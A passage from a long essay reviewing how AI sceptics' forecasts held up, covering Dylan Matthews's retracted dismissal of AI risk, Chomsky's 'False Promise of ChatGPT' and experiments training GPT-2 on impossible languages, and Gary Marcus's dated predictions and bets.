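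Matthews also attacked an argument that some attendees had made to him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives. If so, even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction saves more lives, on average, than any charity for the poor. If a donation lowers the risk by one part in 10³⁰, it saves an average of 10²² lives, over a trillion times the number of people now alive. Matthews replied, in a passage reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021), that this logic could defend almost anything. For example, a wizard could use it to demand money for a spell to save humanity, however unlikely he was to be telling the truth.

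The objection is a good one, and Matthews was answering arguments people had made to him. But it doesn't apply to a worry based on an ordinary probability. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is about 80 million people alive today, without counting future generations. Matthews could dismiss the worry only if he thought the real probability was extremely small, and he had not shown that it was.

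Effective altruists replied at once. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, devoted *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) to the argument about tiny probabilities, and Matthews later called him the most persuasive of his critics. Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI risk* identified factual errors and gaps in the background research that Carey thought undermined major parts of Matthews's case. A third reply, *Effective altruism is a big tent*, called the article well worth reading.

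### Two habits

Matthews retracted his view of AI in 2026, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot*, "Eleven years onward, it is extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." By then he had left journalism for the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which funds a lot of AI safety research. He therefore has a stake in the question, though readers can check his reasons for themselves.

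He blamed himself for dismissing a possibility that the people he had met all took seriously, which was that AI might improve quickly and change society a great deal. He did not blame himself for failing to share their views, which differed then and still do. He traced the dismissal to two habits.

The first was trust in mainstream institutions. In 2015, only a small community seemed worried. He had reasoned that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists did, and banks and insurers would be preparing. He now thinks these institutions are worse at predicting than he had thought, or have little reason to try.

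Banks' and insurers' silence about AI was weak evidence, because they mostly prepare for kinds of losses they have seen before. Suppose they had a 95% chance of saying nothing in 2015 if powerful AI was a century away, and an 85% chance if it was a decade away. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so their silence should hardly have changed his view. Nobody in 2015 had a record for AI comparable to climate scientists' decades of measurements.

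Some AI researchers had also spoken up. Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author, spoke on the conference's main panel, and he and many others in the field had signed an open letter that January calling for research on keeping AI beneficial. A year later, *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk published on Idle Words, observed that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and some Silicon Valley investors already found the argument about dangerous AI persuasive. Matthews could have known much of this from his own notes.

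The second habit was a distaste for anything that seemed like "futurism". He thought of himself as a grumpy empiricist. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were testing them, but he thought a machine that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination.

Matthews had some excuse for being wrong. In the summer of 2015 OpenAI did not exist, and nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The case for worrying rested on abstract reasoning and extrapolation. Matthews still thinks such reasoning is treacherous, and cites the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as an example of it going badly. Physical evidence could mislead too. In 2009 one of Aaronson's readers suggested that the Singularity would be closer than it looked if, within ten years, a car could drive its owner downtown in rush hour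 without trouble. Nobody could buy such a car by 2019, but OpenAI had GPT-3 a year later.

Nobody in 2009 or 2015 had evidence that would have justified predicting ChatGPT for 2022. But both men could have given a fairly early arrival a probability well above zero, which would have greatly changed how they responded later. As with Caplan's first A, the starting probability matters as much as the evidence. The same evidence that moves one person from 5% to 72% moves another from one in a million to only about one in 20,000.

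In 2015, Matthews would have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth outright. Now he is extremely sceptical of such forecasts. He still doesn't expect AI-run robot factories in the desert anytime soon, but he says he would listen to someone who made the case.

### Progress and danger

Matthews thinks his most important change is that he now trusts the people who were predicting powerful AI and its dangers "much, much more". He admits that this is a blunt rule, since the group disagrees about a lot. He supports it with the predictions about AI in 2025 that two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made at the end of 2024. He reports that the predictions were very accurate, except that Cotra and Wildeford expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. Like Norvig, he has decided to give more weight to the track record than to the method.

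But Matthews picked the group after learning who had been right, and the Extropians would have looked much the same beforehand. Some members of the group were also right for the wrong reasons. A reader named Andrei told Aaronson that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky's writings had led him to expect a revival of AI built on hand-written rules, and that he had found neural networks boring.

More importantly, the record is mostly about what AI can do. A forecaster may predict test scores and company revenues very well and be wrong about whether machines will turn on people, because the second claim depends on what goals training produces and whether anyone can correct them. People who had all seen the same chatbots in 2023 still disagreed enormously about this. Among those Aaronson called doomers, estimates of the chance that AI would destroy humanity ranged from 10% to 95%, while Davis put an apocalypse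 caused mainly by AI at under 1% over 200 years. Aaronson's own figure was 2%. He obtained it, as a joke, by taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his rationalist friends might find sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might:

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.001} \approx 0.022$$

He said the figure covered only the classic story in which a superintelligent machine pursues some pointless goal and kills everyone. He thought a catastrophe in which AI played some part was much more likely.

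The sceptics of twenty years ago were also right to expect many warning signs before any superintelligence. Aaronson recalled in September 2026 that they found it wildly implausible that one would suddenly emerge from a hacker's basement. The signs have since appeared, and he thinks people who promised to take AI seriously when that happened should now keep their promise.

Progress in AI has nevertheless removed the main reason many people had for not examining the danger. Aaronson read Yudkowsky with an open mind around 2006 but rejected his ideas because he thought powerful AI was absurdly remote. In October 2026, in a post reproduced with *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), he announced that he was teaching a course on keeping AI systems under control. He called it "Yudkowsky Studies" and described it as an appropriate punishment. The ideas still have to be judged on their merits, and he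 notes that the field has no textbook or agreed body of theorems.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) takes a similar position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He grants that believers in rapid progress have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics. He doubts that AI will improve itself, surpass everyone and transform the world within a few years, but thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of the change. He also says that none of those arguments is decisive, so sceptics must allow that the believers may be right.

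In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, the blogger henryaj agrees that Matthews misjudged AI but argues that the effective altruists who judged it correctly helped build what they feared. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, which made chatbots useful. Others in the movement worked out the scaling laws, which gave investors the confidence to fund enormous training runs. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer for the company's next language model, although many researchers there doubted the idea would work and some wanted to scale up more gradually. He then left to found Anthropic, another frontier AI company.

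The blogger compares this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard urged his colleagues to keep the idea quiet, and pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he feared that Germany would build one. In the blogger's view, effective altruists skipped the first step of urging secrecy.

If this is right, the movement did take a wrong turn in 2015, but not for the reason Matthews gave. He thought AI was too speculative to deserve attention, while the complaint now is that the attention sped up AI development. Matthews sees Chris Olah's role in founding Anthropic and Amanda Askell's work on the personality of its model Claude as proof that the people he met had made good bets. Henryaj could see the same careers as part of the harm.

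The blogger admits that other people might have built the same systems anyway. If rival companies would have scaled up language models at about the same time, the movement did less harm than henryaj fears. Some critics argue that companies might also have done the safety research without the movement, because customers want reliable products. In that case, the movement did less good than Matthews believes.

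## Noam Chomsky and the argument that language models cannot explain

Aaronson and Matthews had doubted AI without calling it impossible, so they could change their predicted dates and keep most of their other views. Noam Chomsky, whose work has shaped linguistics since the 1950s, had an objection in principle, which Hofstadter never shared. In March 2023 he and two co-authors wrote that language models teach us nothing about human language and that there are things they can never do. They presented these claims as a single argument, but the two have held up very differently.

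### Rules that nobody counts

English speakers turn "The dog will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A child who had heard only short questions like this might guess that the rule is to move the third word. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, the linguist Hunter (2024) goes through the standard demonstration that this guess fails. Moving the third word turns "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" Moving the first "will" fails on "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", and moving the last one fails on "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark". Speakers move the "will" that belongs to the main clause, wherever it appears. Human languages have many rules about phrases, but linguists know of none that can be stated only by counting words.

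Chomsky thinks children never consider counting rules because they are born with constraints, which he calls universal grammar. In his view, these constraints also explain how children learn a language so quickly from the little they hear. It follows that some languages are easy to describe but impossible for a child to acquire in the normal way. In 1991, long before ChatGPT, he wrote that anyone who knows something about universal grammar "can readily design languages that will be unattainable by the language faculty", a remark quoted in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024).

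If a machine learns English as easily as it learns a version of English whose rules depend on counting words, its success with English does not help explain why people speak languages built from phrases, because it would have learned either kind.

### Two claims in one essay

Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company, published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They granted that ChatGPT and similar programs could help with computer programming or suggest rhymes for light verse. But they argued that the programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If this is true, a language model is a bad theory of human language, however well it writes.

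They also argued that machine learning can only describe and predict, whereas intelligence includes saying what could not be the case, and why. A person who drops an apple, for example, can explain that it would not have fallen without gravity. In their view, because the programs cannot explain the rules of syntax, they "may well predict, incorrectly" that "John is too stubborn to talk to" means John won't talk to people. It actually means that nobody can reason with him. Adding "Bill" to the end reverses the roles, so that John is the one who won't talk. Chomsky and his co-authors thought a program would go wrong by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where John still eats something after the last words are dropped.

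A machine that can learn any language should be able to learn the meaning of one English sentence, so the claim about science does not support the claim about capability and, if anything, counts against it. Chomsky and his colleagues avoided this difficulty by equating the programs' learning with memorising. If that were right, the programs would fail on anything they had not seen. But this is a third claim, separate from the other two, and they gave no evidence for it in the essay.

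Being able to explain something is also different from being an explanation of it. A linguistics professor can explain English syntax but is not a theory of it. Likewise, a language model could explain grammar very well even if its own workings explained nothing about how children learn language.

### Trying the examples

Readers could immediately test the sentence about John on ChatGPT. In a 2023 discussion on the website MetaFilter, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"*, a user called justkevin asked ChatGPT what the sentence meant. ChatGPT correctly answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions.

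This is one answer to one question, and ChatGPT's training text probably contained discussions of the question, because Chomsky had used the same four sentences about John in his 1986 book *Knowledge of Language*. Chomsky and his co-authors also wrote only that programs "may well" get the example wrong. Still, they chose it to show a limit that no such program could overcome, and they apparently reported no test.

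Harder questions produced better evidence. Critics of language models had asked them to pretend that "glart" names a group of alien creatures and also means to please, and then to judge whether a sentence made up entirely of "glarts" and "glart" was grammatical. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) admitted that they weren't sure of the answer themselves. When they tried the question on the latest models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had wanted. It added that the words would fill different roles if "glart" worked like the verb "like", whose subject is the one who is pleased. Futrell and Mahowald don't generally approve of judging models by single prompts. But this answer explained a rule of syntax and described what would change if the rule were different, and Chomsky and colleagues had claimed that language models could do neither.

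The claim about what "could not be the case" has slightly more support. The essay quoted Sherlock Holmes on eliminating the impossible, and *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports how often models give a higher probability to a possible event than to an impossible one. For instance, it is unlikely that an astronaut would deliver a letter and impossible that its own stamp would, but the word "stamp" is much more likely to appear near "letter". On comparisons of roughly this kind, the open model Yi-1.5-9B favoured the possible event only 23% of the time, far worse than guessing. When the possible event was also a typical one, it did so 96% of the time. So the raw probabilities of these fairly small models mix up what can happen with which words go together. This doesn't show that a model would answer wrongly if asked whether stamps deliver letters.

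"The False Promise of ChatGPT" also described a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT listed arguments on both sides and said that as an AI it had no personal perspective. The essay called this "the moral indifference born of unintelligence". But it had explained a few paragraphs earlier that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could say on controversial subjects, so the answer reveals little about what ChatGPT could do without those restrictions.

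The half of the argument about capability has failed. A commenter in *chomsky on chatgpt link*, on LessWrong, wrote that he would have agreed if Chomsky had said only that this particular chatbot was still behind some people in some respects. But Chomsky and his co-authors had written that the predictions of such systems "will always be superficial and dubious". Three and a half years later, AI systems were producing the proofs that Aaronson's wife found so alien, and a proof shows why something has to be true.

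### Aaronson's attack and Marcus's defence

Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI, answered the essay on his blog. He called Chomsky and other critics of language models "self-certain, hostile, and smug" and was delighted that even many AI experts who disliked the models would not defend the essay. The quotation is taken from *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, in which Marcus, a hostile reader, argued that the three adjectives fitted Aaronson's own post. Marcus also correctly objected that Aaronson had treated Chomsky's career as a failed effort to build talking machines, when Chomsky has spent it studying how people acquire language. Aaronson had to add a correction. OpenAI's success with ChatGPT therefore does not make Chomsky's life's work a failure, though Chomsky did invite the confusion by making predictions about the machines.

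Marcus conceded that the essay was overwritten, thin on evidence and careless with anecdotes, and he agreed with the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski that the falling apple example was weak. But he defended its conclusion, arguing that language models "don't reliably understand the world". This is a more modest claim than Chomsky's, because an unreliable model may become reliable, whereas Chomsky had called the defects ineradicable.

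Hinton joined the argument on an email list. A former student of his had asked ChatGPT how many legs the rear left side of a cat has, and it said four. Hinton put the question to a young man with a learning disability who manages well in the world, and he also said four. Hinton asked Marcus whether he was really happy to infer from occasional misunderstanding that ChatGPT never understands. Marcus replied that a stopped clock is right twice a day, but nobody credits it with occasionally understanding time. A few answers, right or wrong, prove little about understanding. Neither example settles whether something that answers correctly nearly all the time understands, which is a philosophical question.

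Chomsky emailed Marcus moments after the post appeared. He compared language models to a physical theory that covers both things that happen and things that can't, without distinguishing them, and so contributes nothing to physics. He added that better models would only make the flaw clearer, "since by the same token they will improve their performance for impossible systems". This argument is useful because it makes a testable prediction and because impressive chatbots alone would not refute his claim about science.

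Chomsky said little more after the essay. On a podcast that year he maintained that the models' failure to distinguish what is humanly possible from what is not "can't be modified", and in April he answered critics of the essay in an interview reproduced by chomsky.info (2023). In June 2023 he had a stroke, which his wife confirmed publicly a year later. The experiments that bear most directly on his argument came after the stroke, so his silence about them is not evidence of what he thinks.

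### Teaching GPT-2 impossible English

Chomsky and his colleagues linked to only one study to support their claim that programs learn possible and impossible languages with equal ease. That 2020 study, by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, tested recurrent networks, an older type than the one behind ChatGPT. It found that they could learn to match verbs to their subjects even in partly reversed sentences. Nobody had yet thoroughly tested the newer type.

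Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran one. They took a collection of English text called BabyLM, which researchers had put together to resemble what a child takes in, and rewrote every sentence by a fixed recipe to create an impossible language. They made twelve such languages. In one, they shuffled the words of each sentence at random. In another, they gave all sentences of the same length the same scrambled order. They also reversed sentences, and they moved the ending of the verb, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", with the marker S always four words after the verb. Then they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each language, five times over, and measured the perplexity:

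$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

where L is the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

GPT-2 did worse on the impossible languages than on the matching versions of English. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by the fixed scrambles. The differences were small for reversed sentences and displaced verb markers, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the markers more closely. GPT-2 learned to predict the S four words late, but more slowly and with less confidence than when the S came straight after the verb. They rejected the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

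Bowers and Mitchell, who wrote the 2020 study, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). They pointed out that a random shuffle has no structure, so any learner must fail on it. The fixed scrambles, they added, amount to a separate language for every sentence length, and learning many languages is bound to be harder than learning one. They argued that the important result was that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who had helped to run the experiment, replied that every impossible language in it was to some degree harder to learn than English.

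Hunter's objection is the most damaging because it concerns the experiment's design. Kallini and colleagues compared a marker next to the verb with a marker four words away, so GPT-2 may have learned the first pattern better only because the distance was shorter. Chomsky's theory is about two ways of deciding where the marker goes. A rule that counts words gives "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". A rule based on phrases, which puts the marker after the object, gives "He clean the bookshelf S with glee". Under the theory, a learner like a child should find the phrase rule much easier, but the experiment did not test it.

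### More languages and bigger models

Later studies disagree. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on the same sentences in 12 languages and on scrambled or reversed versions of each. In 11 of the 12, the real language was easier for the model than all its impossible versions at every stage of training. In Italian, one lightly shuffled version tied with the original. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English with its words shuffled in groups of three, so low perplexity does not show that people can learn a language.

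Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found a weaker advantage for real languages. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language did better in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. That count gives near-ties the same weight as clear wins, and one of the alterations only swapped two words near the start of the sentence, which could hardly make much difference. When the alteration was a light shuffle of neighbouring words, the real language did better in eight of nine comparisons. Their tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and training settings also differed from those of the other teams, and they acknowledge that this might have affected the results.

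McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated the effect of distance by inventing tiny languages. They interleaved several independent sequences, as in writing A1B2C3 instead of ABC123, so that the nearest symbols gave no clue to the next one. Even with up to eight useless symbols in between, GPT-2 always got within 1% of the best possible loss, though learning took longer the further back the useful symbols were. So GPT-2's bias toward nearby symbols slows its learning but doesn't limit what it can learn, at least in languages with six symbols.

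All of these teams used small models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested Chomsky's prediction that better models would also do better on impossible languages. They took already trained models of up to 14 billion parameters and trained them further on altered English. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered text than on the matching control.

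| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| Same scramble for each length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |

The gap shrinks as models grow when the alteration follows a rule, but widens for random shuffles, which have no rule to find. So Chomsky's prediction was right for the languages that matter to his argument. Size isn't the only factor, since the smallest Qwen model, trained on twice as much text, did better than a Llama model six times its size.

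However, these models had read trillions of words of ordinary language before Jia and colleagues showed them any altered sentences, so they were more like an adult learning a code than a child learning to talk. Chomsky acknowledged in his email that people can acquire impossible languages "as puzzles". According to Futrell and Mahowald, volunteers in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian, although brain scans suggested that they used different regions. Nobody has scanned a child who grew up speaking an impossible language, because raising a child that way would be unethical.

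### Does ChatGPT refute Chomsky?

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, used language models to argue against Chomsky. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition had long said that nobody could learn a grammar from examples without inborn knowledge of grammar. Language models learned grammar even though engineers had put none into them. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), Piantadosi concludes that the models undermine strong claims of innateness and are themselves genuine theories of language. In an earlier preprint, he had made the stronger claims that they undermine "virtually every strong claim" of innateness and had bypassed Chomsky's "entire" framework.

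In the best-known reply to Piantadosi, *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) object that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than a model reads, and that linguists were always trying to explain how they do it. By Jia and colleagues' figures, Llama 3.2 read about 9 trillion tokens, some 90,000 times the 100 million words of the full BabyLM collection. A learner without inborn grammar can evidently master English from that much text. Piantadosi's argument would need a learner that can do so from about as much language as a child hears, and GPT-2 trained on BabyLM is far from fluent.

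Futrell and Mahowald take a position in between. They think linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know, and they don't want models to replace it. But a researcher who believed in the 1980s that networks could learn language from its patterns of use could now say "I knew it could work!", and they doubt that a follower of Chomsky could. They think inborn constraints may well exist, but may be softer than Chomsky supposed and less specific to language, like GPT-2's preference for nearby clues. They also deny that a learner has to fail at impossible languages before researchers can learn anything by studying it.

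The dispute on that point is no longer about data. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose studying the models' failures to distinguish possible from impossible languages. Today's models have near-perfect memory for the text in front of them, and people don't, so the researchers suggest weakening that memory to see whether impossible languages become harder to learn. If they do, that would hint at why human languages are the way they are.

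Chomsky's scientific claim is therefore still open, though not as he worded it. His claim of "equal facility" is false for small models trained from scratch on heavily scrambled text, and close to true for reversed sentences and for large models already trained on English. Neither result shows whether a network without inborn grammar shares a child's preference for rules based on phrases over rules based on counting words. Hunter's comparison would test that directly if someone trained a model from scratch on about as much language as a child hears, with the marker the same distance from the verb under both rules.

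## Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron, sceptics with dated predictions

Chomsky's essay made only a few testable claims. Gary Marcus, who defended its conclusion while conceding many of its faults, has published hundreds of posts on what language models cannot do, often with dated predictions. Ed Zitron, whose newsletter attacks the AI industry and especially its finances, has also made many forecasts. Both men have kept their views, and other writers have checked their records claim by claim.

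### Copying a number that ends in 1

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was criticising neural networks long before large language models appeared. He set out his main argument in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In one of his examples from that period, an engineer trains a simple network to copy eight-digit binary numbers, using only the 128 even ones, which all end in 0. When given an odd number, the network typically copies the first seven digits but puts a 0 at the end. A person who had seen the same examples would just copy the number.

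The learning rule explains the mistake. During training, the weight w on a connection changes by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\delta\,x$$

where η is the step size, δ measures how much the receiving neuron contributed to the error, and x is the input that travels along the connection. The last digit was 0 in every example, so x was always 0 and its weights never moved. The network learned nothing about what a final 1 means. A programmer would write "output = input", where "input" is a variable that can stand for any number, and the rule would work at once for numbers nobody had tried. Marcus calls operations of this kind symbolic and thinks reliable reasoning requires them. He therefore recommends neurosymbolic AI, in which neural networks recognise patterns and conventional programs do the planning and reasoning.

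The demonstration is correct, but only for that type of network. Transformers reuse the same weights at every position in a text, so they learn to copy much more generally. Marcus has since moved to harder examples. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a model with two billion parameters that still got many multiplications wrong after researchers trained it on 50 million arithmetic problems. He remarked that 70% is a great score for free throws but a terrible one for multiplication, since 47,323 × 19,223 has only one answer. He wrote that no amount of data would make such models truly understand multiplication.

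In 2025 Marcus found a better example in a paper by Apple researchers on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 4 disks need 15 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. Language models solved the small versions and failed on the large ones. By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves 4 disks about 98% of the time and 10 disks about 36% of the time. Its success with few disks can make it look as if it knows the rule, but a conventional program that follows the rule doesn't get worse as disks are added.

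The best evidence in Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* comes from a Tufts University group that tested robots on a version of the puzzle with blocks. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, and the best purely neural system succeeded 34% of the time. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. But the researchers had built it for this purpose, as Marcus acknowledges, and it too did worse with an extra block.

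### Hitting a wall

In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws like the one Kaplan and colleagues had measured were not laws of physics and might stop holding, and that the field needed hybrids of deep learning and symbolic AI.

At the start of 2025, Marcus reviewed his predictions and counted the 2022 claim as apparently confirmed, because many people in the industry had said in the previous two months that making models bigger was producing smaller improvements. More recently, he complained on X that people misremember the essay. He says he argued only that scaling language models would not by itself produce AGI, and that they would need symbolic tools.

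The narrower claim has held up fairly well. Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies small gains from each doubling, and after 2024 the laboratories put much more effort into other methods, above all the reinforcement learning behind o1. But this kind of reinforcement learning is also deep learning. Anyone who took the title literally in 2022 would have expected less than GPT-4, and far less than the systems of 2026.

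Marcus had the same disagreement with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, a few months after the essay. Alexander had predicted that the many flaws of the image generator DALL-E would soon disappear, citing Marcus's own lists of GPT's mistakes, most of which later versions no longer made. Marcus agreed that newer versions were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think that the "underlying problem" had changed.

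Alexander was right about the lists. A specific mistake that someone has published is unlikely to be a permanent limit. GPT-3 could answer most of the questions Marcus had used against GPT-2, and GPT-4 could answer most of those he had used against GPT-3. When Marcus tested the free version of ChatGPT in early 2025, a reader put the same questions to o1 and found none of the errors.

"Models still make things up" is a much safer forecast, partly because it doesn't specify a rate. It is true of a model that invents a fact in one answer out of five and of one that does so in one out of 10,000, although a lawyer or doctor could use the second model for things that would be reckless with the first.

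### Seven predictions about GPT-4

Marcus published seven predictions in December 2022, less than three months before GPT-4 appeared.

- GPT-4 would make foolish errors that users could not anticipate. It did, as Landsburg's economics exam showed.
- It would solve many problems that had defeated its predecessors but would still reason unreliably about physics, medicine, mathematics and people. This was true of GPT-4, but in mathematics later models have left the prediction far behind.
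- It would state falsehoods fluently, and its safeguards would be too weak in some cases and too strict in others. Later models have these faults too, to a lesser degree.
- Programmers would not be able to connect its output reliably to databases or virtual assistants. This was largely true at first. By 2026 coding agents depended on such connections.
- It would not be a general intelligence on its own. It wasn't.
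- Nobody would have solved alignment, the problem of getting a system to do reliably what people want. Nobody has.
- Language models would prove to be only part of an eventual AGI, which would also need explicit knowledge and tools for reasoning. Marcus called this one "still pending" in January 2025, and people now argue about what would count.

Marcus judged that his list had largely held true for every model released in 2024. He deserves credit for its accuracy, but in most of the items he predicted that the next model would share a fault of the models that existed in 2022. Such predictions are likely to hold over three months, but they did much worse over four years, as the items on mathematics and on connecting models to other programs show.

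### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

The New Year review contains 25 new predictions, which Marcus sorted into three levels of confidence. He was highly confident of 17, and nine of these were that something would continue, such as unreliability, hallucinations, mistakes in reasoning, copyright lawsuits and weak American regulation. He also predicted that there would be no AGI, that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Nearly all of these predictions came true. Elon Musk had guessed otherwise about AGI, saying in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any person by around the end of 2025. Marcus and an investor offered him a $10 million bet, described in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk never publicly accepted, and would have lost.

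Marcus's six medium-confidence predictions did less well. He thought the valuations of the big AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's more than tripled, to $500 billion. American and Chinese models became more alike, as he expected, but no European models caught up, as he had thought some would. He was right that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, would still have trouble with physics. His prediction that companies' adoption of AI would remain "tentative" can't be checked because he set no threshold.

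Marcus gave low confidence to two predictions that turned out to be among his best. The first was a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The second was that there might be no huge leap across the board, and that models like o1 might instead become very good wherever engineers could create high-quality synthetic training data, while improving only slightly elsewhere. GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, while progress in mathematics and programming was rapid.

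In the same review, Marcus graded himself, sometimes severely. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would manage another big funding round. He gave himself partial credit for calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment. He also noted that o3, the successor to o1 that OpenAI had just announced, might be an exception to his claim that the models of 2024 were all roughly at GPT-4's level, and this exception turned out to matter more than the claim.

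### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus had been offering bets for some time. In June 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk over his forecasts, but again no one accepted. At the end of 2024, Marcus finally found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, sets out a bet on ten tasks, none of which involves robots. Six are to follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate short biographies, learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. Three more are to write a Pulitzer-quality book, write an Oscar-quality screenplay and make a Nobel-quality scientific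 discovery, each "with little or no human involvement". The last is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Brundage wins if judges both men accept decide that AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. The systems may be somewhat specialised, and a task counts if a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of a person's work would be enough to do it.

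Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if Brundage wins. The terms therefore favoured Brundage only if he was more than 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance in early January 2025. Because the money goes to charity either way, the two men are mostly betting their reputations.

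The bet is still open, with about a year to run. The task that looks closest to done is converting other people's proofs into a form that computers can check. In 2022 Marcus predicted that AI would not be able to do this even in 2029. *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* quotes his forecast, and traders on that question put the chance that he is wrong at 82%. By autumn 2026, AI systems were proving major theorems in a form that computers could check, which is a slightly different task. After a mathematician objected to the bet's wording, the two men softened it to 20 successes on 20 papers that rely only on results already in formal libraries.

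Brundage can miss two tasks and still win, and the book and the screenplay are the obvious ones to give up. He would then need all the others, including the discovery. Whether the discovery counts would depend heavily on the phrase about human involvement and on Marcus's opinion of the mathematics of 2026.

### 2,218 claims and two machine graders

davegoldblatt, in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, went much further than any list of highlights. He took all 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and had language models extract every testable claim, 2,218 in all. Claude and ChatGPT then graded the claims separately against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and a further step reconciled their verdicts.

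The title gives Goldblatt's overall conclusion about the claims that could be checked. Marcus did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault, such as a security weakness, and worst on the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, which he repeated more often as the evidence against it piled up. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, Goldblatt said the models marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted.

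Other users soon found weaknesses. No human had checked the verdicts. ChatGPT had graded broad themes against documents published by AI companies, which rarely discuss their own failures. Claude had graded the individual claims without recording reasons or sources, so when somebody asked why it had accepted a claim about Tesla, Goldblatt admitted he had nothing to show. He called the work "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict".

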